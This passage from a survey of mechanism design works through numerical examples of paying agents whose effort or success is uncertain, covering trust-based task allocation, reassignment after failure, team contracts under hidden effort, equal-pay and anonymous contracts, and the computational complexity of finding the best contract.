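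Agent 2 can profit from this by claiming that B costs it only 1, which makes the project look worth 1. It then waits for the result of A. If A fails, which happens nine times in ten, agent 2 skips B and pays 1. If A succeeds, it completes B and keeps 29 − 5 = 24. On average it gains 0.1 × 24 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 by combining a false report with a deliberate failure.

The payer can prevent this by choosing among plans that say when to stop as well as who does what. Here the plan would be to attempt B only if A succeeds, which is worth 1.5 with honest reports. If the others report honestly and follow the plan, any combination of lying and skipping tasks by one agent results in a plan the payer could have chosen, and the payer has already chosen the best one. The argument requires that the payer sees the result of each task and that agents learn nothing along the way that the payer cannot see.

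Later papers address part of the question. In *Creating incentives to prevent execution failures*, Zhang and de Weerdt study agents who may refuse to carry out an agreed plan. They show that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is then no longer truthful and can leave honest agents with a loss, and they propose payments that take account of what the agents actually did. But in *Reassignment-Based Strategy-Proof Mechanism for Interdependent Task Allocation*, Ghoneim and Rintanen class this as a model of intentional failure, unlike the accidental failures that Porter and colleagues model. The question remains open for agents who may fail in either way.

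### When others judge an agent's reliability

Agents may also depend on one another for information. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* gives the example of PoorRender Ltd, a contractor that believes its images are good enough for a feature film, although the film company disagrees. The company therefore asks every contractor to estimate every contractor's chance of success. It then combines the answers, most simply by averaging them, into one figure that the paper calls trust.

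This gives contractors a reason to disparage their rivals. In one example, a task is worth 1 and two agents can attempt it at no cost.

| | Agent 1's chance | Agent 2's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's opinion | 0.6 | 1 |
| Agent 2's opinion | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Agent 2 should get the task. But if agent 1 says that agent 2 has no chance, agent 2's average falls to 0.3 and agent 1 wins. Under a simple extension of SingleTask, the payer would ignore agent 1's opinions when setting agent 1's price and use agent 2's own estimate of 0.6. Agent 1 then expects to gain 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 from the lie.

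The solution is to give the losers a stake in the result too. If the task succeeds, the winner receives V minus a fixed amount, and each loser receives V minus both the winner's reported cost and a fixed amount of its own. If the task fails, each payment is lower by V. An agent cannot influence its own fixed amount. In the example, agent 1 now expects 0.8 minus its fixed amount if agent 2 does the task and 0.7 minus the same amount if agent 1 does it, so lying would reduce agent 1's expected payoff by 0.1.

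The payer wants the fixed amounts to be large, but not so large that agents refuse to take part. It therefore sets each agent's amount at the best welfare available without that agent, assuming the agent has the worst possible opinion of everyone else. If opinions can be anything from 0 to 1, this gives 0.3 for each agent in the example. The payer then pays 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1 on average for a task worth only 0.8 on average. If it knew that no opinion could be below 0.6, it could set both amounts at 0.6, pay only 0.4 on average and keep 0.4.

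The payer also has to report honestly whether the task succeeded. With fixed amounts of 0.6, it pays each agent 0.4 after a success and collects 0.6 from each after a failure, so it would gain 2 by denying a success. *Trust-Based Mechanisms* argues that a client will not do this because it wants the contractor to stay in business for the next job. That argument does not protect a contractor hired only once. The paper's version for many clients is safer because a neutral centre makes the payments, and a client's payment does not depend on what it reports about its own task.

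### Which ways of combining opinions work

Zhao and colleagues extend their condition on valuations to the rule for combining opinions, stating that the trust-based mechanism is truthful ex post if and only if the valuations and the rule are both multilinear. For the rule, this means that the combined figure must change linearly with each opinion when the others stay fixed. The average and the product of all the opinions meet this condition, but the minimum does not. If one of two opinions is 0.5, raising the other from 0 to 0.5 raises the minimum, but raising it further has no effect.

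In their ride-sharing example, either Bob or Tom could drive Alice to a party. Suppose the trip is worth 20 in total if Bob drives and 18 if Tom drives. Bob is certain he will go, but Tom and Alice each put his chance at 0.8. These three estimates average about 0.87, which reduces the value of Bob's offer to 17.3, so Alice rides with Tom.

The "only if" part of the theorem conflicts with the claim in *Trust-Based Mechanisms* that any rule for combining opinions will do. Zhao and colleagues omit their proof, and which claim is right seems to depend on what the opinions mean. If the combined figure is the true chance of success, even when it is the lowest opinion, payments based on the actual result give every agent an interest in choosing the assignment with the highest true welfare. Honesty is then best under any combining rule.

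But suppose each opinion is the chance that its holder will approve the finished work, and people judge independently. The product is then the chance that everyone approves, and the average is the chance that a randomly chosen judge approves. The chance of success under any other test based on their verdicts is also multilinear in the opinions, so it cannot in general equal the lowest opinion. A payer who used the lowest opinion anyway would sometimes choose the wrong agent, and the others could gain by lying to correct the mistake.

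*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) describes a more general solution, which the trust-based mechanism and the parcel mechanism both resemble. The payer uses the agents' reports to choose an outcome, and the agents report again once they have seen what that outcome is worth to them. The payer then settles the payments. Each agent's payment depends on the others' second reports but not on its own, so it has no reason to lie in the second round, though no positive reason to tell the truth either. The trust-based and parcel mechanisms use the completion vector in place of this second round.

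### Giving a failed task to someone else

So far each task has had only one attempt. Porter and colleagues note that trying again with another agent can benefit the payer and reduce the agents' risk. The SingleTask example shows how large the effect can be. Its three agents have costs of 30, 100 and 60 and chances of success of 0.5, 1 and 0.9. The task is worth 210, and the best single attempt, agent 3's, has an expected welfare of 129.

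If the payer can pass the task on after a failure, it should start with agent 1, the cheapest and least reliable. Agent 3 comes next and agent 2 last. Expected welfare is then

0.5 × 210 − 30 + 0.5 × (129 + 0.1 × 110) = 145.

Without agent 1, the payer would start with agent 3 and expect 140. Agent 1 therefore receives 210 − 140 = 70 if it succeeds. If it fails, the others can still expect 140, so agent 1 receives nothing and pays no fine. It gains 5 on average. The payer keeps 119.5 on average, compared with 110 with only one attempt.

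Ghoneim and Rintanen instead use reassignment to make honesty a dominant strategy again. In their model, no task fails by chance, and agents fail only at tasks they falsely claimed they could do. They prove that even then, no efficient mechanism with a single round of assignments can make honesty a dominant strategy. If the payer pays only for completed tasks, an agent may understate its cost for a task that a rival would otherwise fail at, so that its own later tasks can still go ahead. If the payer also pays for tasks that never started, it needs to know what they would have cost.

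Their mechanism reassigns a failed task to the agent with the next-lowest reported cost. An agent that causes any failure is paid nothing, even for the tasks it completed. Every other agent receives, for each task it completes, the lowest cost reported by a rival that has not failed at that task, or the task's full value if no rival reported a cost below that value.

In their example, an investment company wants seven improvements made to a piece of land in a fixed order. Each improvement is worth 10. Two contractors report these costs, where a dash means the contractor cannot do the task.

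| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contractor | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 | – | 6 |
| Second contractor | 15 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

The second contractor is lying about tasks 1, 3 and 6, none of which it can do. It wins task 3 and fails, so the first contractor takes over. The second contractor then fails at task 6, which nobody else can do, and work stops. The first contractor has completed tasks 1, 3 and 5, for which it receives 10, 10 and 8, and it gains 15 after costs of 13. The second contractor has spent 9 on tasks 2 and 4 and receives nothing. If it had been honest, it would have received 13 for the same two tasks and gained 4.

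When everyone is honest, the payer never loses money under this mechanism, but only because the model excludes joint value between tasks. Each task must be worth at least its own cost, which rules out delivering a parcel in stages when it is worth nothing until it arrives. The payer can also lose money if agents have limited capacity. For example, an agent might be able to do either of two tasks but not both, and gain more from the one that is worse for total welfare. It would then deny being able to do the other unless the payer offered more than that task is worth.

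The penalty for failure would also be harsh if honest attempts could fail. A contractor that was 90 per cent reliable at each of five tasks would have a 41 per cent chance of failing at least once and losing all its pay. Ghoneim and Rintanen suggest letting an agent try again if it can do the task but was unlucky. The payer would then need to know whether the agent had really tried.

### Computing the best assignment

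All these mechanisms require the payer to find the best assignment, and usually to find it again with each agent left out in turn. This is easy when tasks are independent, because the payer can compare the agents one task at a time. It is harder with joint values, since just listing the value of every combination of completed tasks takes 1,024 entries for ten tasks and over a million for twenty.

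Uncertainty makes the search harder still. A computer can quickly find the cheapest route through a network in which nothing fails. Porter and colleagues point out that if parcels can get lost and the payer may buy any set of roads, including spare ones, the problem becomes PSPACE-hard, which means no known method solves large cases quickly. Once the payer knows the assignment, estimating the payments is easier, because it can simulate successes and failures many times and take the average.

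The simulations in *Trust-Based Mechanisms* measure this computing time, not how people or software agents behave. With 20 clients and 15 contractors, the longest times to find an assignment were as follows.

| Number of tasks | Longest time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34 seconds |
| 8 | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 3 days |

The main difficulty is that a task's expected value depends on who does it, so the payer has to consider every combination of contractors. If each of the 20 clients wants all five tasks and all 15 contractors bid for everything, there are 20 × 15⁵, or about 15 million, possibilities. The running times were measured on computers from before 2010. Faster machines would cut them, but each additional task could still multiply the possibilities by 15.

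Accepting a nearly optimal assignment can give agents a reason to lie. An agent whose pay rises with total welfare will lie if a false report leads the payer's program to a better assignment than the truth does. Porter and colleagues note that attempts to combine approximation with payments that induce truthful reports have rarely succeeded, except when each agent's private information is a single number.

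A safer shortcut is to restrict the possible assignments in advance and then find the exact optimum among them. Zhao and colleagues suggest this for ride-sharing, where a service could allow at most two passengers per car and no changes of car. These limits may exclude the best plan overall, but they do not depend on anyone's report, so honest reporting still leads to the best plan they allow.

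## When only the team's joint result can be seen

When a payer can see only whether a whole project worked, it cannot pay each agent for its own part. *Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2006) gives the example of a message crossing a network whose links have different owners. The sender learns whether the message arrived, but can rarely measure how much priority or bandwidth each owner gave it.

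The paper's title is now the name of the general problem, in which the chance of success depends on which agents try. Let f(S) be the chance that the project succeeds when only the agents in the set S try. The payer promises agent i a payment of bᵢ if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails; limited liability rules out fines.

The attempt constraint is the same as for a single agent, except that both chances of success now depend on what the other agents do. If the rest of S tries, agent i, whose attempt costs cᵢ, tries only if

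bᵢ ≥ cᵢ / (f(S) − f(S without i)).

The denominator is the agent's marginal effect, which is how much its attempt raises the chance of success when the rest of the team is trying. If the payer offers every agent in S exactly this payment and everyone else nothing, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice.

The payment an agent needs therefore depends on its cost of trying and on how much its effort raises the team's chance of success. An agent whose colleagues would probably succeed without it needs a much larger payment than one whose absence would ruin the project, because the first agent would usually be paid even if it didn't try.

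When agents choose how hard to work instead of whether to work, motivating one can also make the others more productive. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2024) find that the strength of an agent's incentives should then be proportional to both its marginal productivity and a measure of how strongly its work complements that of productive colleagues.

### A project with two parts

Suppose two agents each handle one part of a project, and trying costs each agent 1. A part works with probability 0.8 if its agent tries and 0.2 if not, independently of the other part. The project may need both parts to work, or one working part may be enough.

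| | Both parts necessary | One part enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if both agents try | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Chance of success if one tries | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Chance of success if neither tries | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Each agent's marginal effect when the other tries | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Smallest success payment to each | 2.08 | 8.33 |
| Average pay to each | 1.33 | 8.00 |

If the payer could see each part, it would pay an agent 1/(0.8 − 0.2) = 1.67 when that agent's part worked, which is also 1.33 on average. Seeing the parts separately therefore saves the payer nothing when the project needs both. An agent's effort makes its own part four times as likely to work (0.8 compared with 0.2) and a joint success four times as likely (0.64 compared with 0.16), so the joint result is equally good evidence of effort.

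This holds for any number of necessary parts, as long as the agents are risk-neutral. With ten agents, average pay is still 1.33 each, but the project succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and each agent receives 12.42 when it does. Risk-averse agents would much prefer to be paid for their own parts.

When one successful part is enough for the project to succeed, a joint success is weak evidence that a given agent tried, since it is only 1.14 times as likely if the agent did. The payer spends 16 on average to make both agents try, compared with 2.67 if it could see each part's result. Adding a third agent would raise average pay from 8 to 41.33 per agent. A payer that hires backups therefore gains much more from checking each part than one whose project fails if any part fails.

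Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial agency*, study the value of seeing effort itself, which would let the payer give each agent just 1 for trying. They divide the payer's profit when it sees effort by its profit when it does not, and look for the project value V at which this ratio is largest. When both parts are necessary, the largest ratio is 4.75, at V = 4.44. With n necessary parts it is

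(0.8/0.2)ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 − 0.2/0.8,

or about 257 for five agents. When one part is enough, the largest ratio with two agents is only 1.57. The paper proves that it never exceeds 2n when the agents are substitutes, meaning that each one's marginal effect shrinks as others join in.

Babaioff and colleagues conclude that monitoring effort may be particularly worthwhile when agents complement one another. But their measure, the ratio of the payer's profit with monitoring to its profit without, can be large simply because the payer earns almost nothing without monitoring. With complements and a project value V of 4.44, monitoring raises profit from 0.18 to 0.84, and this gain of 0.67 is the largest at any project value. When the agents are substitutes, so that one part is enough, and V is 118.75, the ratio is only 1.14, but monitoring raises profit from 98 to 112. A payer deciding whether to buy monitoring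 should compare its price with the gain in money, which in this example is far larger with substitutes.

### Whom to hire

When both parts are necessary, the payer keeps 0.64V − 2.67 on average if it hires both agents, 0.16V − 1.33 if it hires one, and 0.04V if it hires nobody. Hiring just one is never best, so the payer hires nobody if V is below 4.44 and both agents if V is higher.

When one part is enough, the payer hires the first agent at V = 3.65 but doesn't hire the second until V reaches 118.75. A second attempt adds more value than it costs once V passes 8.33, so between 8.33 and 118.75 the payer goes without a worthwhile backup because effort is hidden. Babaioff and colleagues prove that the same patterns hold for any number of identical agents. The payer adds agents one at a time if one part is enough, but hires all of them or none if every part is necessary, in which case a small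 change in the project's value can create or dissolve the whole team.

A payer that sees only the joint result may also leave out a more productive agent. In one of their examples, three agents each have a cost of 1 and the project is worth 200. Working alone, agent 1 succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and agents 2 and 3 each succeed 1 per cent of the time. Agents 1 and 3 together succeed 99.01 per cent of the time, and agents 2 and 3 together succeed 99 per cent. A payer that could see effort would hire agents 1 and 3.

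But when agent 1 is trying, agent 3 raises the team's chance of success by only about 4 percentage points and needs a success payment of almost 25. Agent 3 adds 98 points when agent 2 is trying, and then needs only 1.02. The payer therefore hires agents 2 and 3 and keeps about 196 on average, compared with 172 from hiring agents 1 and 3 and 189 from hiring agent 1 alone.

### When neither agent tries

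When both parts are necessary, the smallest payments also allow an equilibrium in which neither agent tries. Each agent receives 2.08 for a success because its attempt adds 0.48 to the chance of success if the other agent also tries. If the other is idle, an attempt adds only 0.12, which brings the agent 0.25 on average and costs it 1. An agent that doubts the other will try therefore has good reason to stay idle. Babaioff and colleagues assume that the payer can suggest the equilibrium it prefers and that the agents will follow the suggestion.

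Winter, in *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003), looks for payments that make both agents trying the only equilibrium. One agent must be willing to try even if the other does not, which requires a payment just over 1/0.12 = 8.33. The other can then count on that attempt and needs only a little more than 2.08, so identical agents doing identical work receive very different pay. Equal payments would both have to be above 8.33, because at any lower amount neither agent would want to be the only one trying.

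Tiny differences between the agents can decide who gets the larger payment. If one agent's cost were 1.00 and the other's 1.01, the payer would save money by paying the agent with the lower cost four times as much as the other.

Letting one agent watch the other can be cheaper still. Suppose the second agent sees whether the first tried before deciding whether to try itself. With a success payment just above 2.08, the second agent tries only if the first did. The first agent's attempt now raises the chance of success from 0.04 to 0.64, so a success payment of 1/0.60 = 1.67 is enough for the first agent.

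| Arrangement when both parts are necessary | Success payments | Total average pay | Can both stay idle in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest payments | 2.08 and 2.08 | 2.67 | Yes |
| Equal payments with no bad equilibrium | 8.33 and 8.33 | 10.67 | No |
| Winter's unequal payments | 8.33 and 2.08 | 6.67 | No |
| Second agent watches the first | 1.67 and 2.08 | 2.40 | No |

When one successful part is enough, letting the second agent see whether the first one tried does not reduce the payments needed. A payment of 8.33 makes the second agent try whatever the first one did, so the first agent's attempt still raises the team's chance of success by 0.12. There is also no equilibrium in which both stay idle, because an agent's attempt is worth more when the other is idle.

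Winter's remedy works even if the agents hold the worst possible beliefs about each other, which may be more protection than the payer needs. An agent that thinks its colleague is as likely to try as not expects its own attempt to add 0.30 to the team's chance of success, so a payment of 3.33 on success would persuade it to try. Paying both agents this amount costs 4.27 on average, well below the 6.67 for unequal pay, but it fails if they are more pessimistic. In a laboratory experiment, Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2010) found that unequal rewards can increase effort by helping team members coordinate, but that the effect depends strongly on how the members' efforts combine.

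### The cost of equal pay

Some organisations want equal pay for its own sake. *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* (2026) mentions Suma Wholefoods, a British wholesaler that pays its workers equally because it regards each of them as a co-owner whose contribution is essential. The paper also studies a looser rule that limits the ratio between any two agents' payments.

If the lowest payments that would get two agents to work are 2 and 8, equal pay raises the total from 10 to 16, unless the payer drops the more expensive agent. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (2026) compares the payer's best profit with and without the rule that everyone hired must be paid the same. In the worst case, the profit without the rule is larger by a factor that grows in proportion to log n/log log n, where n is the number of agents. Going from a thousand agents to a million multiplies this factor by only about 1.5.

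*Fair Team Contracts* (2025) uses a fairness condition that allows some differences in pay. The best contract that meets this condition sets a common minimum share of the project's value, and gives an agent more only if the minimum is too small to make that agent try. Leaving aside at most one agent, nobody in the team receives more than twice as much as anyone else.

### Teams that share everything they produce

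A partnership has no outside payer, so its members divide whatever they produce. Suppose two partners each choose an effort level a, at a cost of a²/2, and each unit of effort produces 10. The efficient effort is 10 each, which produces 200 at a total cost of 100. But if they split the output equally, each partner keeps 5 of every 10 it adds, so it chooses an effort of 5. Output falls to 100, and the surplus after costs falls from 100 to 75.

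Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no other way of dividing the output solves this problem. The theorem covers teams of two or more whose members choose effort on a continuous scale and can see only total output. If the rule always hands out exactly what the team produces, the efficient efforts cannot be an equilibrium. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on the article, gives a full proof. Its main steps are as follows:

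1. Suppose one member slackens slightly, so that output falls by a small amount ε. Nobody knows who slackened, so the pay of every member must fall by enough to have deterred that member.
2. At the efficient effort levels, the last bit of effort costs about as much as it produces. A member who lets output fall by ε therefore saves about ε in effort, and must lose at least that much in pay.
3. With n members, total pay must fall by about nε. But a team that shares exactly what it produces can cut total pay by only ε.

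The contradiction disappears if the team can give up some of its output. In the example, each partner could receive 60 if output reaches 200 and nothing if it falls short. Working at the efficient level costs a partner 50, leaving a gain of 10, and a partner who slackens even slightly loses the whole 60. This threat is credible only if an outsider takes the output when the team misses its target. Otherwise the partners would prefer to split an output of, say, 199 between them. Holmstrom saw this as a new role for the payer, and suggested that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships.

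In the example, the outsider keeps 80 if the team produces 200 but 199 if it produces 199, so the outsider would gain by secretly paying one partner to work less. The target also allows an equilibrium in which no partner works, because a partner working alone would have to spend 200 on effort to earn 60.

If agents can only try or not try, full sharing sometimes works. Suppose the two-part project is worth 10 and the agents split this equally. When both parts are necessary, each agent's share of 5 is well above the 2.08 it needs, so there is an equilibrium in which both try. When one part is enough, a second attempt adds 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 in value and costs 1, but it earns the agent only 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, so one agent stays idle even though its attempt would be worthwhile.

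Rasmusen (1987) found that the theorem need not hold if the members dislike risk. The team can then punish poor output with a lottery among its members, which keeps all the money in the team. For example, two partners might split an output of 200 equally but toss a coin for the whole amount if output is only 190. With square-root utility, each partner gets a utility of 10 from a certain 100 but an average of only 6.9 from the coin toss.

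### Computing a good team contract

For any given team, the payment formula gives the payer's best contract and its average profit:

f(S) × (V − the sum of cᵢ/(f(S) − f(S without i)) over all agents in S).

Choosing the team is the hard part, because thirty agents can form more than a billion teams, and adding one agent may change the payment that every other agent needs. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) mentions a hospital that contracts with a team of physicians and a technology company that hires several engineers.

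The best team is easy to find when every part is necessary and all attempts cost the same. The payer can rank the agents by how many times more likely each agent's part is to work if that agent tries. Babaioff and colleagues showed that the best team always consists of the top agents on this list, so with thirty agents the payer needs to compare only 31 teams.

Researchers have now worked out how the difficulty depends on the way the agents' efforts combine. The next table draws mainly on *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026). In the table, a fast algorithm is one whose running time grows only moderately with the number of agents.

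| How the agents' efforts combine | What a fast algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Each agent adds a fixed amount | A profit as close to the best as the payer wants |
| Agents belong to groups, and only a limited number in each group count | The same |
| The project assigns agents to different jobs, and its value comes from the best matching | A fixed share of the best profit, but not a share as close to 100 per cent as the payer wants |
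| Any other pattern of substitutes | A fixed share of the best profit |
| "Ultra" functions, which allow some complementarity | No useful share in general |

Matching agents to jobs is hard because removing one agent can set off a chain of reassignments, which makes that agent's marginal effect, and so its pay, depend on the whole team. When agents are in groups instead, the payer can always find a best team in which every agent contributes to the result. Each agent's marginal effect is then its own fixed contribution, so its pay does not depend on who else is in the team.

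The share of the best profit that algorithms can guarantee for substitutes has risen sharply. A 2023 algorithm that could look up the chance of success for only one team at a time guaranteed 1/642.7, or about 0.16 per cent. Feldman and colleagues raised this to 1/6.128, or 16 per cent, and *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised it to 1/2.311, or 43 per cent. These are worst-case guarantees, so an algorithm may do much better on an ordinary project. They assume the payer knows every agent's cost and can find out the chance of success for any team.

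Most of these results also assume that the payer can choose which equilibrium the agents play. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for substitutes that doesn't need this assumption. It finds payments under which every equilibrium yields at least a fixed share of the best profit, even when each agent can choose among several actions. The method starts from payments that give no agent a reason to drop any of its planned work. It then doubles them and adds a tiny amount, which ensures that every equilibrium has at least half the planned chance of success. Doubling does not work for complements. In the two-part project that needs both parts, doubling raises each payment to 4.17, but an agent with an idle colleague would still gain only 0.5 in expected payment from an attempt that costs 1.

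### Telling agents how much their effort matters

The payer may know more than the agents about how much each attempt will help. *Transparency in Team Contracts* studies whether the payer should tell them. In the model, the payer commits in advance to a policy on what it will reveal. It then learns the facts, sends all the agents the same message and offers payments that can depend on that message.

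Suppose a project is worth 100 if it succeeds, and two agents can each try at a cost of 5. One agent's attempt adds 0.6 to the chance of success and the other's adds 0.2. Only the payer knows which agent is which, and each agent thinks it is equally likely to be either one. If the payer tells them nothing, each expects to add 0.4 and will try if promised 12.50 for success. After paying both agents, the payer keeps 75 when the project succeeds, which gives an average of 0.8 × 75 = 60.

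If the payer tells them, the more effective agent needs only 8.33, but the other needs 25. The payer would keep 53.33 if it hired both, so it hires only the more effective one and keeps 55. Telling them therefore lowers its profit by 5, or about 8 per cent.

Dütting and colleagues prove that when agents are substitutes, full openness always preserves at least three quarters of the profit from the best disclosure policy, and at least eight ninths when there is only one agent. The proof starts from the team that the payer would hire if it revealed nothing. Suppose the facts show that an agent's marginal effect is only a fraction t of what the agent expected. The agent now needs 1/t times its original payment. If the payer kept the agent with probability t and dismissed it otherwise, the average promised payment would not change. The payer would lose, on average, t(1 − t) of the agent's expected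 effect, which is never more than a quarter. Dismissing a substitute also makes the remaining agents' attempts matter more, so they need no extra pay.

When agents complement one another, dismissing one costs the payer more, and openness can cost it the whole profit. Suppose a project worth 100 succeeds with probability 0.8 if two agents both try, and trying costs each of them 31. If only one tries, the more capable agent succeeds with probability 0.3 and the other always fails. Again, the agents think each is equally likely to be the more capable one.

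If they learn who is more capable, that agent needs 31/0.8 = 38.75 and the other needs 31/0.5 = 62. The total of 100.75 is more than the project is worth. Hiring only the more capable agent would require paying 103.33, so the payer hires nobody and earns nothing. If neither agent knows, each expects to add 0.65 and needs 47.69, for a total of 95.38. The payer then keeps 3.69 on average.

In the paper's own example, the payer also makes zero profit under full openness, but secrecy leaves it with only 1/779 of the output. The loss from openness is therefore unlimited as a ratio but can be tiny in money. Secrecy also doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. In the example with payments of 47.69, an agent that expects its colleague to stay idle would gain only about 7 by trying, at a cost of 31.

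## Paying all successful agents by the same rule

When the payer can see each agent's own result, the cheapest contract pays each agent c/p for a success, where c is the agent's cost of trying and p is its chance of success. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time, but trying costs one 0.1 and the other 0.01. The cheapest success payments are then 0.2 and 0.02, so one agent gets ten times as much as the other for the same result, which people may find unfair. Brüstle and colleagues observe that such contracts pay less capable agents more, because c/p is higher for agents that are more expensive or less reliable.

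They therefore study anonymous contracts, under which a successful agent's pay can depend only on how many agents succeed. If exactly j agents succeed, each of them receives wⱼ and everyone else receives nothing. In their model, each completed task adds 1 to the payer's value, and an agent that doesn't try never succeeds.

### One price for every success

The simplest anonymous contract is uniform, meaning it pays the same amount w for every success. An agent then expects pw from trying, whatever the others do, so it tries if w is above c/p, its cost per expected success, and stays idle if w is below it. Apart from ties, there is only one equilibrium, in which the agents with the lowest c/p try.

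In the opening example, a price of 0.2 makes both agents try. The payer keeps 0.8 on average, compared with 0.89 if it could pay them different prices. The 0.09 difference is the cheaper agent's rent. A price of 0.02 would attract only the cheaper agent and leave the payer with 0.49.

To find the best price, the payer ranks the agents by c/p. Paying just enough to attract the first k of them leaves it with

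(1 − cₖ/pₖ)(p₁ + … + pₖ),

and it chooses the k that makes this largest. A payer that offers one contract to a single agent of unknown type solves the same problem, if each type is equally likely.

### When pay depends on how many succeed

Other anonymous contracts pay an agent more, or less, for succeeding alone than for succeeding with others. An agent's choice then depends on who else is trying. Brüstle and colleagues prove that an equilibrium still always exists, even if some payments are fines, by showing that agents who change their minds one at a time can't cycle.

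A shorter argument uses a score for each possible team, equal to the expected value of w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ, where k is the number of successes, minus the team's attempt costs. An agent that starts trying adds one more success with probability p, and that success increases the sum by the amount the agent would receive. The score therefore rises by the agent's expected gain. Since every profitable switch raises the score and there are finitely many teams, the switching must stop.

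But it can stop in very different places. Suppose one agent succeeds 2 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.01, and another succeeds 99 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.495. The contract pays 0.5 to an agent that succeeds alone and nothing if both succeed. If the reliable agent is trying, the other has almost no chance of succeeding alone, so it stays idle and the payer keeps 0.495. If the unreliable agent is trying, it breaks even. The reliable agent would then expect a payment of only 0.485, less than its cost, so it stays idle and the payer keeps 0.01. Brüstle and colleagues show that the ratio between two such outcomes can be arbitrarily large. A uniform price of 0.5 avoids the problem here because both agents have a c/p of 0.5 and are therefore willing to try. The payer then keeps the whole expected welfare of 0.505.

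### What the common rule costs the payer

A uniform price costs the payer little if every agent's costs are low relative to what it produces. For example, if no agent's c/p is above 0.5, the payer can keep at least half of the expected welfare by offering 0.5 to everyone. But to attract agents whose attempts are only just worthwhile, the payer must raise the price for everyone.

Suppose four agents each succeed half the time, at costs of 0, 0.25, 0.333 and 0.375. If all of them try, expected welfare is 1.04. The payer's expected profit is 0.5 however many of the four it attracts, because the rise in pay needed to attract each extra agent cancels what that agent brings in. As more agents are added in the same pattern, the ratio of welfare to profit grows like the logarithm of their number. Fines can't help, because any anonymous rule gives the same average pay to agents with the same chance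 of success, and that pay has to cover the highest cost among those who try.

Without fines, differences in reliability can make matters worse. Suppose there are ten agents, each twice as likely to succeed as the one before, with chances running from 0.001 to 0.512. Each adds 0.0005 to expected welfare after costs. To attract the most reliable agent, the payer must set the price at 0.999, which leaves it almost nothing from the others. No uniform price earns the payer more than about 0.001, a fifth of the total welfare. Brüstle and colleagues prove that varying pay with the number of successes can't remove losses of this kind, and that a uniform price does nearly as well as any anonymous contract without fines can guarantee. In the table, n is the number of agents and Q is the highest chance of success divided by the lowest.

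| Largest possible ratio of welfare to the payer's best profit | All chances equal | All chances different |
|---|---|---|
| No fines | Grows like log n | At most 1 + ln(Qn), and never above n |
| Fines allowed | Grows like log n | 1 |

With a hundred agents and a tenfold spread in reliability, the limit without fines is 7.9. The last entry is surprising because it means the payer can keep everything when fines are possible and no two agents are equally reliable.

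It can do so because agents with different chances of success face different odds of succeeding alone. Suppose agent 1 succeeds half the time at a cost of 0.1 and agent 2 succeeds 60 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.3. When agent 1 succeeds, agent 2 has also succeeded 60 per cent of the time. When agent 2 succeeds, agent 1 has done so only 50 per cent of the time. A rule that rewards sole successes and fines joint ones therefore pays agent 2 more per success, although it treats both alike. Here the payer can give 2 for a sole success and charge each agent 1 if both succeed. Average pay is then

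0.5 × (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1) = 0.1 for agent 1, and
0.6 × (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1) = 0.3 for agent 2.

Each agent just covers its cost, and the payer keeps the full welfare of 0.7, compared with 0.6 under the best anonymous contract without fines and 0.55 under the best uniform price.

This is hard to use in practice. If agent 2 succeeded 51 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.255, the payer would have to pay an agent 15.50 for succeeding alone and charge each agent 14.50 when both succeeded, on tasks worth 1. Small mistakes about the agents' reliability would cause large losses. An agent that learned of the other's success would also want to hide its own. Because both agents only break even, one may stay idle, and the payer then loses money on the other. With two agents, a slightly higher average payment to each prevents that.

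### Equal pay for the agents the payer hires

*Equal-Pay Contracts* studies a looser rule, under which the payer chooses whom to hire but must pay everyone it hires the same. One of its examples is the salary supplement that many universities give professors who win research grants, set at the same fraction of base salary for everyone.

The right to choose matters there because the payer sees only the team's joint result and can't tell which agents contributed. A payer that sees each agent's result and offers a uniform price below the value of a task has no reason to turn anyone away, since every success brings a profit.

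The log n/log log n loss from equal pay can arise even when each agent adds a fixed amount to the chance of success. This doesn't show that equal pay loses less than anonymity does, because the two losses have different benchmarks. The loss from equal pay is relative to the best unequal contract for a joint result, which already leaves rents to the agents, whereas Brüstle and colleagues compare profit with total expected welfare.

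Equal pay makes the best contract easier to find when the agents' contributions add up. For any common payment, the payer can list the agents willing to work for it and hire the most productive ones, so it only has to try each possible payment and team size. If payments can differ, finding the exact best contract is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

### Sharing one prize

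Another anonymous contract divides a prize of B equally among the successful agents, so each receives wⱼ = B/j when j agents succeed. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time, independently of each other. An agent that tries alone expects 0.5B. If both try, a successful agent gets the whole prize half the time and half the prize the other half of the time, so each agent expects 0.5 × (0.5B + 0.5 × B/2) = 0.375B. With a prize of 100, an agent expects 50 if it tries alone and 37.5 if both try, so who tries depends on their attempt costs.

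| Attempt costs | Who tries |
|---|---|
| Both below 37.50 | Both |
| One below 37.50, the other above it | Only the cheaper agent |
| Both between 37.50 and 50 | Either agent, but not both |
| One between 37.50 and 50, the other above 50 | Only the cheaper agent |
| Both above 50 | Nobody |

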